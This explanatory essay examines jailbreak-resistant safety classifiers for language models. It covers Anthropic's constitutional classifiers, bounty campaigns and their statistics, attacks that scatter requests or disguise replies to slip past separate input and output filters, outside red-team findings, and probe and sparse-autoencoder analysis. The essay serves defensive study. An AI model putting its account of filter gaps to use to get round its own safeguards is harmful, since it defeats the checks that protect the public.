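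The researchers built a prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people tried and nobody got all ten answers, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. From usage logs, the researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they report the total as over 3,000 hours. One entry seemed to succeed, but only because a software error had released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply.

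The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. The team then trained classifiers that needed less compute from Claude 3.5 Haiku, this time to block information about chemical weapons. Out of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

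In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try for a week to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants put in about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Sharma and colleagues judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. They point out that an automatic grader told participants how well they were doing, whereas a real attacker would have to test the model's instructions by following them. They also left the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker, however, would have more than a week.

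### Why separate checks left a gap

Whether "add two spoonfuls of the powder" is dangerous depends on what the powder is, and perhaps only the prompt says. Two separate classifiers block a conversation if

a(x) > τ₁ or b(y) > τ₂

where a(x) is the input classifier's score for the prompt x, and b(y) is the output classifier's score for the reply y. Harm can depend on the pair (x, y). If x looks like many harmless prompts and y looks like many harmless replies, no choice of thresholds will catch the pair without also blocking a lot of harmless conversations.

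*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 follow-up from Anthropic by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes two kinds of attack that used this gap. One kind scattered a harmful request through innocent material, so that the prompt looked harmless until the main model combined the pieces. The other got the main model to disguise its reply. These attacks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The difference between those two lower scores worried the team, because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that degrades the answers less.

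The team solved this by replacing both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, as an input classifier does, and then checks the reply in batches of tokens, using the whole conversation as context. A disguised reply is easier to recognise next to the prompt that asked for the disguise. Scattered fragments are also easier to spot once the main model starts to assemble them. The team didn't need a new training method because their existing input classifier worked well in the new role.

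They then compared the two designs in a new round of paid attacks, again with eight forbidden questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered at least six of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate per query.

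Some of this improvement may have come from using a larger classifier. Haiku 3.5 replaced a smaller model for reading the replies, which made the system 50% more expensive. The main models also differed. The separate classifiers protected Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Opus 4, though the team doubts that this mattered much.

### A cheap screen in front of an expensive one

To reduce computation, the team built a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because the larger one checks them before anything is blocked. Its misses matter more because the larger classifier never checks the exchanges it misses. The team therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks, which sent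 about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier.

The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one. If the large one costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. However, switching to a newer and more efficient model for the second stage had already cut the cost threefold, so the cascade itself saved less than a factor of two. Attackers found 5 high-risk jailbreaks in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate.

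The first stage used most of the compute, so the final version replaced it with a linear activation probe. The team estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so average compute fell from 0.43 units to about 0.055. This matches the eightfold reduction that the team reports, and it means the final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the main model.

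Training the probe raised a difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe gives a score at every token. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. The team instead gave each token's penalty the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), with j running over all the tokens

where zₜ is the probe's raw score at token t, smoothed over 16 tokens. If one token scores +4 and another scores −4, the first gets about 3,000 times the weight of the second. The harmless opening then hardly affects training. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy weight, which is appropriate because a single flag cuts off the reply.

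For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, then z is −0.25, which converts to about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore let the exchange through despite the probe's positive score.

Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in shadow mode, scoring conversations without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of them, fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe had escalated. Paid attackers then spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but no universal jailbreak.

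### How much the attack counts show

The table shows the results for the four systems. The intervals are exact 95% Poisson intervals, calculated here from the published counts, and costs are relative to the separate classifiers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval | Cost | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 | 100 | 0.073% |
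| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1–3.2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.1 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01–2.8 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A Poisson distribution describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. If a campaign finds m jailbreaks on average, the probability of finding exactly k is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!. The confidence interval contains every m that makes the observed count reasonably likely. It runs from 0.24 to 7.2 for a count of 2, and from 6.9 to 22.2 for a count of 13. When the intervals are divided by the number of queries, the exchange classifier's interval covers practically all of the separate classifiers' interval.

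It is better to compare the two systems directly, because overlapping intervals don't prove that they are equally strong. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the combined queries. If the systems were equally strong, each of the 15 jailbreaks would have had a 24.5% chance of being found against the exchange classifier, and two or fewer would be found against it about a quarter of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the new design.

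The three later systems together had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the later systems about 4.5% of the time. The later systems are therefore probably harder to break as a group, but the counts can't show which of them is best. The calculation treats queries as interchangeable, but attackers' skill varies, and the team changed the prizes and half of the questions between campaigns.

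The absence of a universal jailbreak against the final system is weaker evidence than it sounds. Attackers had beaten the separate classifiers with four jailbreaks that each got answers to all eight questions. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 such jailbreaks on average, and none 32% of the time. By the 3/n rule, 1,736 hours without a success is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 580 hours or so.

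Hours are also a poor measure of attack effort. The 1,736 hours contained 198,000 attempts, nearly two a minute, so many of them must have been quick variations or the work of scripts. Who attacks can matter more than how long they spend. In the paid programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 queries. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's failure to find any therefore partly reflected which attackers it had attracted.

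Anthropic designed these systems, ran the campaigns and chose the measure of success. It also published the footnote and the raw counts, which let readers check its claims.

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for fewer refusals, since a 40-fold saving is too large to be an accident of measurement. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% came from a small sample of traffic to an earlier build, and Anthropic's later version of the two-classifier design refused only 0.073%. The final rate is about a third lower than that, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

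All of these rates include correctly flagged attacks as well as false alarms. At a rate of 0.05%, few harmless users are flagged. But if only one conversation in 10,000 were hostile, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

### When a second filter helps

Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, it happens to 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. In general, for two filters with the same miss rate m,

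share that both miss = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A fairly low correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent errors. False alarms, meanwhile, can add up to as much as the sum of the two filters' rates.

A strict cascade blocks only what both filters flag, so an attack gets through if either filter misses it. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, the cascade misses 19% when their errors are independent and 10% when they coincide. The cascade therefore reduces compute and false alarms, but it can't catch anything its second stage would have missed. To catch more attacks, the system has to combine both filters' scores, as Anthropic's final version does by averaging them.

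Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a probe and a separate classifier make different errors, using about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used for training. Scores from two separate classifiers agreed more closely than scores from the probe and a separate classifier. Averaging the probe's scores with one classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers' scores, which requires more compute. The team chose the averaging weights on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

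However, the probe and the classifiers learned from the same kind of synthetic data, and a larger constitutional classifier supplied the probe's labels. If the constitution omits some kind of harm, all of them are likely to miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that testing safeguards one at a time made their combinations look stronger than they were, as expected when errors are correlated.

An attacker can also look for inputs that both filters miss. Independence describes an average over a fixed pool of attacks, such as the 7,000 exchanges. Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate the main model's internal activations. But in tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, informed attackers beat probes on open models. Claude's activations are secret, so outsiders have less information, but they can still learn from refusals alone.

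In Google's cascade, by contrast, the probe can also make the final decision. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a Gemini model if the score is in between. The team chose the thresholds on validation data, using an error measure that weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

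Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash and relying on the probe for the rest gave a lower error than using either one on everything. One such cascade did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more inputs to Flash made the results worse, presumably because the probe was already more reliable than Flash on inputs where the probe's score was extreme. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the cost saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

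### What outside testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute has attacked several of these layered systems. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, has described working with Anthropic on the constitutional classifiers and with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that in both cases the team found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them.

AISI's results show that strong safeguards greatly increase the time attackers need. For some kinds of malicious request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, hours of expert work will become a less useful measure of security.

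OpenAI also layers its defenses. Its earlier design, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, used a fast classifier to pick out conversations on sensitive topics such as biology, and one that used more compute to examine them. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations to detect help with cyberattacks, alongside the model's refusals and later analysis of suspicious accounts. OpenAI then improved the refusals. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the classifiers' errors are at least partly independent of the model's, fewer attacks should now get past both.

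In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI likewise calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this claim on its own offline tests and a programme of internal and external attacks.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, probably in the same test. The one attacker who answered all eight questions against Anthropic's exchange classifier reported spending 100 hours. The two tests covered different subjects and involved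 different attackers, so these times can't be used to rank the companies.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. The cybersecurity system is another cascade, in which a probe screens everything and a trained classifier helps decide the suspicious cases. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, instead of being refused.

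Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions (99.3%) in a test that asks models to exploit flaws in a browser component. However, nobody in the test was trying to evade the classifiers, and the first flag came after 27 turns on average.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) describes the restriction on cyberattacks as broken within days, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that one widely publicised claim was not a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the controls were lifted at the end of the month.

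Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon technique was minor. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the incident gave attackers little they didn't already have, but much weaker evidence about whether the classifiers would stop a more dangerous request in a similar disguise.

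Anthropic's explanation depends on what it calls a safety margin. In an invented example, a classifier scores a routine network scan at 3 and a request to build an attack tool at 8, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 3. With a threshold of 4, the classifier still blocks the disguised attack request, which scores 5. With a threshold of 2, it would also block a disguise that lowered the score by 5, but it would block undisguised network scans too. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model, accepting more false alarms so that a small bypass would release only fairly harmless material.

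Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company says testers from CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. By June 30, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Arguments about which bypasses count are likely to continue, so Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with other companies. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities gets the lowest rating, however well it works. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would probably rate at or near the bottom. The scale separates harmless bypasses from dangerous ones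 more clearly than a success rate does. But the developer has an interest in low scores, so outsiders should also score jailbreaks.

Anthropic's handling of biology questions shows how much a production refusal rate depends on policy. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it had not trained a classifier that could separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones precisely enough. In August it rewrote the rules, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now usually reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their research. Anthropic's *System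 Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company kept the same two-form arrangement in September.

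## Finding out which signals a classifier uses

Tests and attack campaigns count a classifier's errors but don't show which signals in a text produced its score. The classifier may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes an input hostile. The system prompt that all the Mosscap prompts share could be such a cue.

Researchers can look for shortcuts inside the model by decomposing a probe's input activations into features with recognisable meanings. They can also change the words of a prompt and see how the score changes. Most of this research concerns linear probes, because their scores are weighted sums of activations.

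### From activations to features

Because single activations have no clear meaning, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list of features z and then tries to rebuild h from that list. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

In this formula σ is a function that sets most of the features to zero, not the sigmoid. Each row of W_enc detects one pattern in the activations, and each column of W_dec is the pattern that one feature adds to the reconstruction. The two b terms are learned offsets.

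For example, suppose h = (2, 1) and three features have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and the offsets −0.5, −1.5 and 0. The sums are 1.5, −0.5 and −1. If σ replaces negative numbers with zero, then z = (1.5, 0, 0), and only one feature is active. If that feature's column in W_dec is (1.2, 0.5) and b_dec is zero, the rebuilt activations are (1.8, 0.75), which is close to h. Training uses no concept labels and adjusts the weights and offsets to make the rebuilding accurate while keeping few features active.

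Real autoencoders are far larger. Fomin used a public one that turns 4,096 activations from Llama-3.1-8B into 131,072 features, with about 47 active at each token. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe an autoencoder with about half a million features that they trained at OpenAI for GPT-4o.

Rebuilding activations from features always loses some information. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a probe trained on the original activations with one trained on the rebuilt ones. The second scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The features may therefore lack some of the information a probe needs to recognise new kinds of attack.

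### How features get their names

An autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To label one, software collects passages on which the feature is strongly active, weakly active and inactive, and a language model describes what the passages that activate it have in common. Smith and colleagues then check the label by asking a model to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

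Automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features can be badly wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A label can also be right but too broad. Another of their features, labelled as mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on prompts translated into French. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded more strongly to the English than to any translation, and not at all to the French. A feature labelled "requests to ignore safety rules" might have the same limitation, and an operator who read only the label would not know.

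### One decision in numbers

Fomin trained a linear classifier on the features instead of the raw activations. Its score is

s = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

where σ is the sigmoid again. Each product w·z is one feature's contribution to the total. Fomin's published example is a role-play jailbreak that leads up to a question about explosive chemistry. The classifier gave it a score of 0.896 and, with a threshold of 0.5, flagged it. These are the ten largest contributions listed:

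| Feature's label | Weight w | Activation z | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic role-play | 9.84 | 1.62 | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 17.55 | 0.77 | 13.44 |
| Non-English text or encoding | 1.77 | 6.09 | 10.79 |
| Dual-mode jailbreaks | 4.04 | 1.00 | 4.05 |
| Chemicals and explosives | 3.22 | 0.98 | 3.16 |
| Robot or persona role-play | 2.88 | 1.05 | 3.01 |
| "Ignore safety" | 3.88 | 0.64 | 2.50 |
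| Inappropriate content involving minors | 5.97 | 0.38 | 2.29 |
| Garbled characters | 1.92 | 1.18 | 2.27 |
| Multilingual text | 2.40 | 0.94 | 2.27 |

Fomin takes the list as evidence that the classifier picked up several real signs of an attack, and the entries for role-play and explosives fit the prompt well. But the list omits negative terms that nearly cancel the ones it shows. The ten listed contributions add up to 59.7, which would give a score of practically 1, while the actual score of 0.896 corresponds to a total of only ln(0.896/0.104), or 2.15. The offset b and the features outside the table must therefore contribute about −57.5.

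The total of 2.15 is also smaller than every contribution in the table. Setting even the last feature to zero would lower the total to −0.12 and the score to 0.47, and the classifier would let the prompt through. That feature is labelled "multilingual text", although the prompt is in plain English. The three features about foreign, encoded or garbled text together contribute 15.3, about a quarter of the sum.

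One possible explanation is that some of these features are active on nearly every prompt. The classifier always reads the same marker at the end of the user's message, and a feature that responds to the marker would add a similar amount to every score. The offset would then cancel it. Comparing each activation with its average, z̄, allows for this:

φ = w · (z − z̄)

If the "non-English" feature had an average activation of 6.0 (an invented figure), its contribution measured from that average would be 1.77 × 0.09, or 0.16, instead of 10.79. Fomin uses this measure elsewhere to compare groups of features, but the published example gives only w·z. Such a breakdown is arithmetically exact for the classifier, but which features look important depends on what they are compared with.

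### Features that depend on one dataset

A large contribution doesn't show whether a feature is a shortcut. To find out, Fomin reused the training runs that leave out one dataset at a time, and calculated a retention score for each feature j:

r_j = minᵢ ( w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j )

Here w_j is the feature's weight after training on all the datasets, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. The retention score is the smallest share of the full weight that remains when any one dataset is removed. For example, suppose a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without the Enron emails, 2.1 without AdvBench and 0.3 without Mosscap. Its retention score is 0.3/2.0, or 0.15, because most of its weight came from Mosscap. A negative score means the weight changed sign when a dataset was removed.

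Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%. Mosscap accounted for six of Llama's 14 shortcuts.

Comparing how often each feature is active on hostile and on harmless prompts would catch only some shortcuts. Eight of the 14 shortcut features were active about equally often on both, which is suspicious in a feature with a large weight. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on hostile prompts, so they looked like real signs of an attack, but one of them kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was missing.

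Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the features and 89.1% using the raw activations from the final layer. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

However, a feature can have a low retention score without being a shortcut. If a feature responds to orders hidden in emails, and only one training dataset contains such orders, removing that dataset would lower the feature's weight even though the cue is genuine. Taking the minimum over so many removals also makes low scores more likely. Fomin found that the stable features separated hostile from harmless prompts better on average, with an effect size of 0.48 compared with 0.31 for the shortcuts. This suggests that the score measures something useful, but it doesn't establish whether a particular feature is a shortcut.

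Fomin proposes multiplying each contribution by the feature's retention, w·z·r, to get more reliable explanations. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of a sample of 1,000 prompts. The new lists probably contain more cues that deserve trust, but they describe the classifier's decision less faithfully. If a shortcut caused a false alarm, its low retention would push it down the list, so the plain contributions would be more useful to an operator investigating that alarm.

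### Removing the shortcuts changes little

Fomin deleted all 14 shortcuts, and the classifier's average AUROC on held-out datasets fell by only 0.1 points, from 0.867 to 0.866. One dataset gained 2.8 points and another lost 2.4. This suggests that the shortcuts were not the reason the classifier did badly on held-out datasets.

Fomin attributes this to other features compensating for the deleted ones. For example, office emails have subject lines, signatures and forwarding headers. If each of these has its own feature, deleting the one for subject lines leaves two that still identify an office email. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in performance on new datasets.

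The deletion may also have been too small to show much. Among the 200 features with the largest weights, 43% counted as shortcuts, so about 70 shortcuts remained after Fomin deleted the 14.

The deletion had only a small effect on the AUROC, even though deleting any one of ten features would reverse the decision in the worked example. This can happen because the AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, and a deletion that lowers most scores by a similar amount hardly changes that ranking. A correct breakdown of one score can therefore be a poor guide to how the classifier would perform without the features it names.

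### Features against raw activations

Features would be more useful if classifiers built on them were also better detectors. There was good reason to expect this, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer ways to go wrong than one trained on thousands of raw activations, which can pick up any accidental pattern in its training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested feature probes on 113 classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then chose again with feature probes among the options. They ended up choosing a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. Feature probes also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled.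 Raw probes usually did better than feature probes when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

Their work also shows how easily a weak baseline can make features look better than they are. A feature probe can take each feature's highest value over all the tokens in a text, instead of reading only the last token. Such probes beat the ordinary last-token methods on 19.6% of the datasets tested. When the researchers added an attention probe, which also reads the whole text, to the ordinary methods, the figure dropped to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results for features kept disappearing once the researchers had found a strong baseline.

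Few of those tasks concern safety, but Smith and colleagues got a similar result for harmful intent. They trained probes on harmful requests from HarmBench, some with jailbreaks added, and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They also included harmless questions about harmful text, such as how many words it contains. On a test with different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless questions, the probe on the model's raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999. A probe on a single sparse autoencoder feature was much worse. Probes on five or more features were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training but did worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

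Smith and colleagues' AUROC of 0.999 looks far too good beside the poor held-out results in Fomin's study. The data and the choice of test most likely explain the gap. Smith and colleagues had removed obvious shortcuts from their training set and included misleading harmless examples. Part of their test also came from AdvBench, which closely resembles the HarmBench requests they trained on.

In Fomin's own comparison, which probe does better depends on the main model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the raw probe had a held-out AUROC of 0.912 and the feature probe 0.838. On Gemma-3-27B, the feature probe did better, with held-out accuracy of 76.2% against 68.3% for the raw probe. But the Gemma comparison uses accuracy at a fixed threshold, and Fomin's best held-out AUROC for that model was 0.920, so the raw probe's low accuracy may come partly from a badly placed threshold rather than from poor ranking.

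Tillman and Mossing are more favourable to features. Their feature probes, which took the maximum over all tokens, generally beat last-token raw probes at detecting harassment, violence and false answers from GPT-4o, given enough training examples. When trained on English and tested on other languages, or trained on conversations and tested on other text, the feature probes generalised worse than the raw ones in two of four cases. Tillman and Mossing did not compare features with attention probes, which had removed much of the features' advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. But with plenty of data, a harassment probe was competitive using only ten features, few enough for a person to inspect one by one.

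The most striking result in favour of features comes from *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), but it needs careful reading. The researchers trained one probe on raw activations and another on a small set of features linked to refusal. Both were trained on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested on jailbreaks that had worked on the main model.

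| Main model | Probe | Accuracy on plain requests | Accuracy on jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Raw activations | 85% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal features | 88% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raw activations | 97% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal features | 83% | 66% |

The refusal features seem to generalise much better to adversarial prompts. However, the researchers appear to have counted a successful jailbreak as "harmless" because the main model had not refused it. If so, the raw probe's 3% means that it classified 97% of the successful jailbreaks as harmful, as an input classifier should. The experiment is good evidence that refusal features predict whether the main model will refuse, but not that they make a better filter.

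Raw activations are the safer default for detection. Features take extra computation to train and run, and are at best occasionally more accurate. They are still useful for inspection, so an operator can classify inputs with a probe on raw activations and use features to study the probe's training data.

### Whether probes read more than words

A simpler way to check what a probe uses is to compare it with a classifier that uses only the words. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases and doesn't use a language model. On familiar data, most of its accuracies were above 95%, while the probes' were above 98%. The test was therefore too easy to distinguish understanding from vocabulary. The probes may still have used something other than word counts, because two different methods can both do well on an easy test.

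For a more direct test, the researchers next had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. The researchers then rephrased the harmless versions with different sentence patterns. For Llama-3.1-8B and the requests based on AdvBench, the share that the probe correctly passed rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. The probe had evidently relied on the phrasing of the AdvBench requests.

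The same probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The main models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful, with accuracies of at least 96.5%. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but they ran that check on the original datasets, which a word counter also handles well, not on the bread-style rewrites.

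In October 2026, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, published a fairer contest. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, so vocabulary alone gives little away. Tsatsos trained probes on seven of eight groups of XSTest prompts and tested them on the eighth, so each test used a kind of prompt that the probe had not seen. Tsatsos then trained on all of XSTest and tested on OR-Bench, a collection by other people. It contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are not, and 655 that are toxic. The first two columns of figures are AUROCs:

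| What the classifier reads | XSTest | OR-Bench | Harmless but harmful-sounding prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Only the text | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, every probe clearly beat the best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters. On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage ranged from 0.20 for the largest model to 0.03 for Llama, where it could be due to chance. At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they partly detect the appearance of harm.

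Even the clear win on XSTest may overstate how much of a prompt's meaning the probes capture. The text-only classifier counts characters and was trained on about 400 short prompts, so it could not learn that different words have similar meanings. The main model learned this from its enormous training data. A probe that used only the meanings of individual words would still have an advantage over the text-only classifier.

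The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues trained probes on paired hostile and harmless datasets that differ in style as well as content, and the probes learned the style. Tsatsos trained probes on pairs of prompts with matching vocabulary, and they learned something more useful, though only part of it transferred to prompts written by other people. The training data seem to matter more here than any fixed limit on what a linear probe can detect.

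The probes in Tsatsos's main experiment kept working on later models trained from the same base, although a probe is normally tied to one model. Their AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On reasoning models derived from the four base models, the unchanged probes still flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so an operator who reuses a probe has to set its threshold again.

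### Faulty data and failures found in advance

Feature analysis has been most useful for finding mistakes in datasets. In an early version of their experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, and they doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

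Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature that responds mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Another feature led them to suspect wrong labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the official one for 25%.

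Ordinary probes could have exposed both faults. When the researchers ran a raw probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. The main advantage of features is convenience, since public autoencoders come with labels and example passages. A developer doesn't need an autoencoder for the model in production, because a fault in the data will also show up in another model's features.

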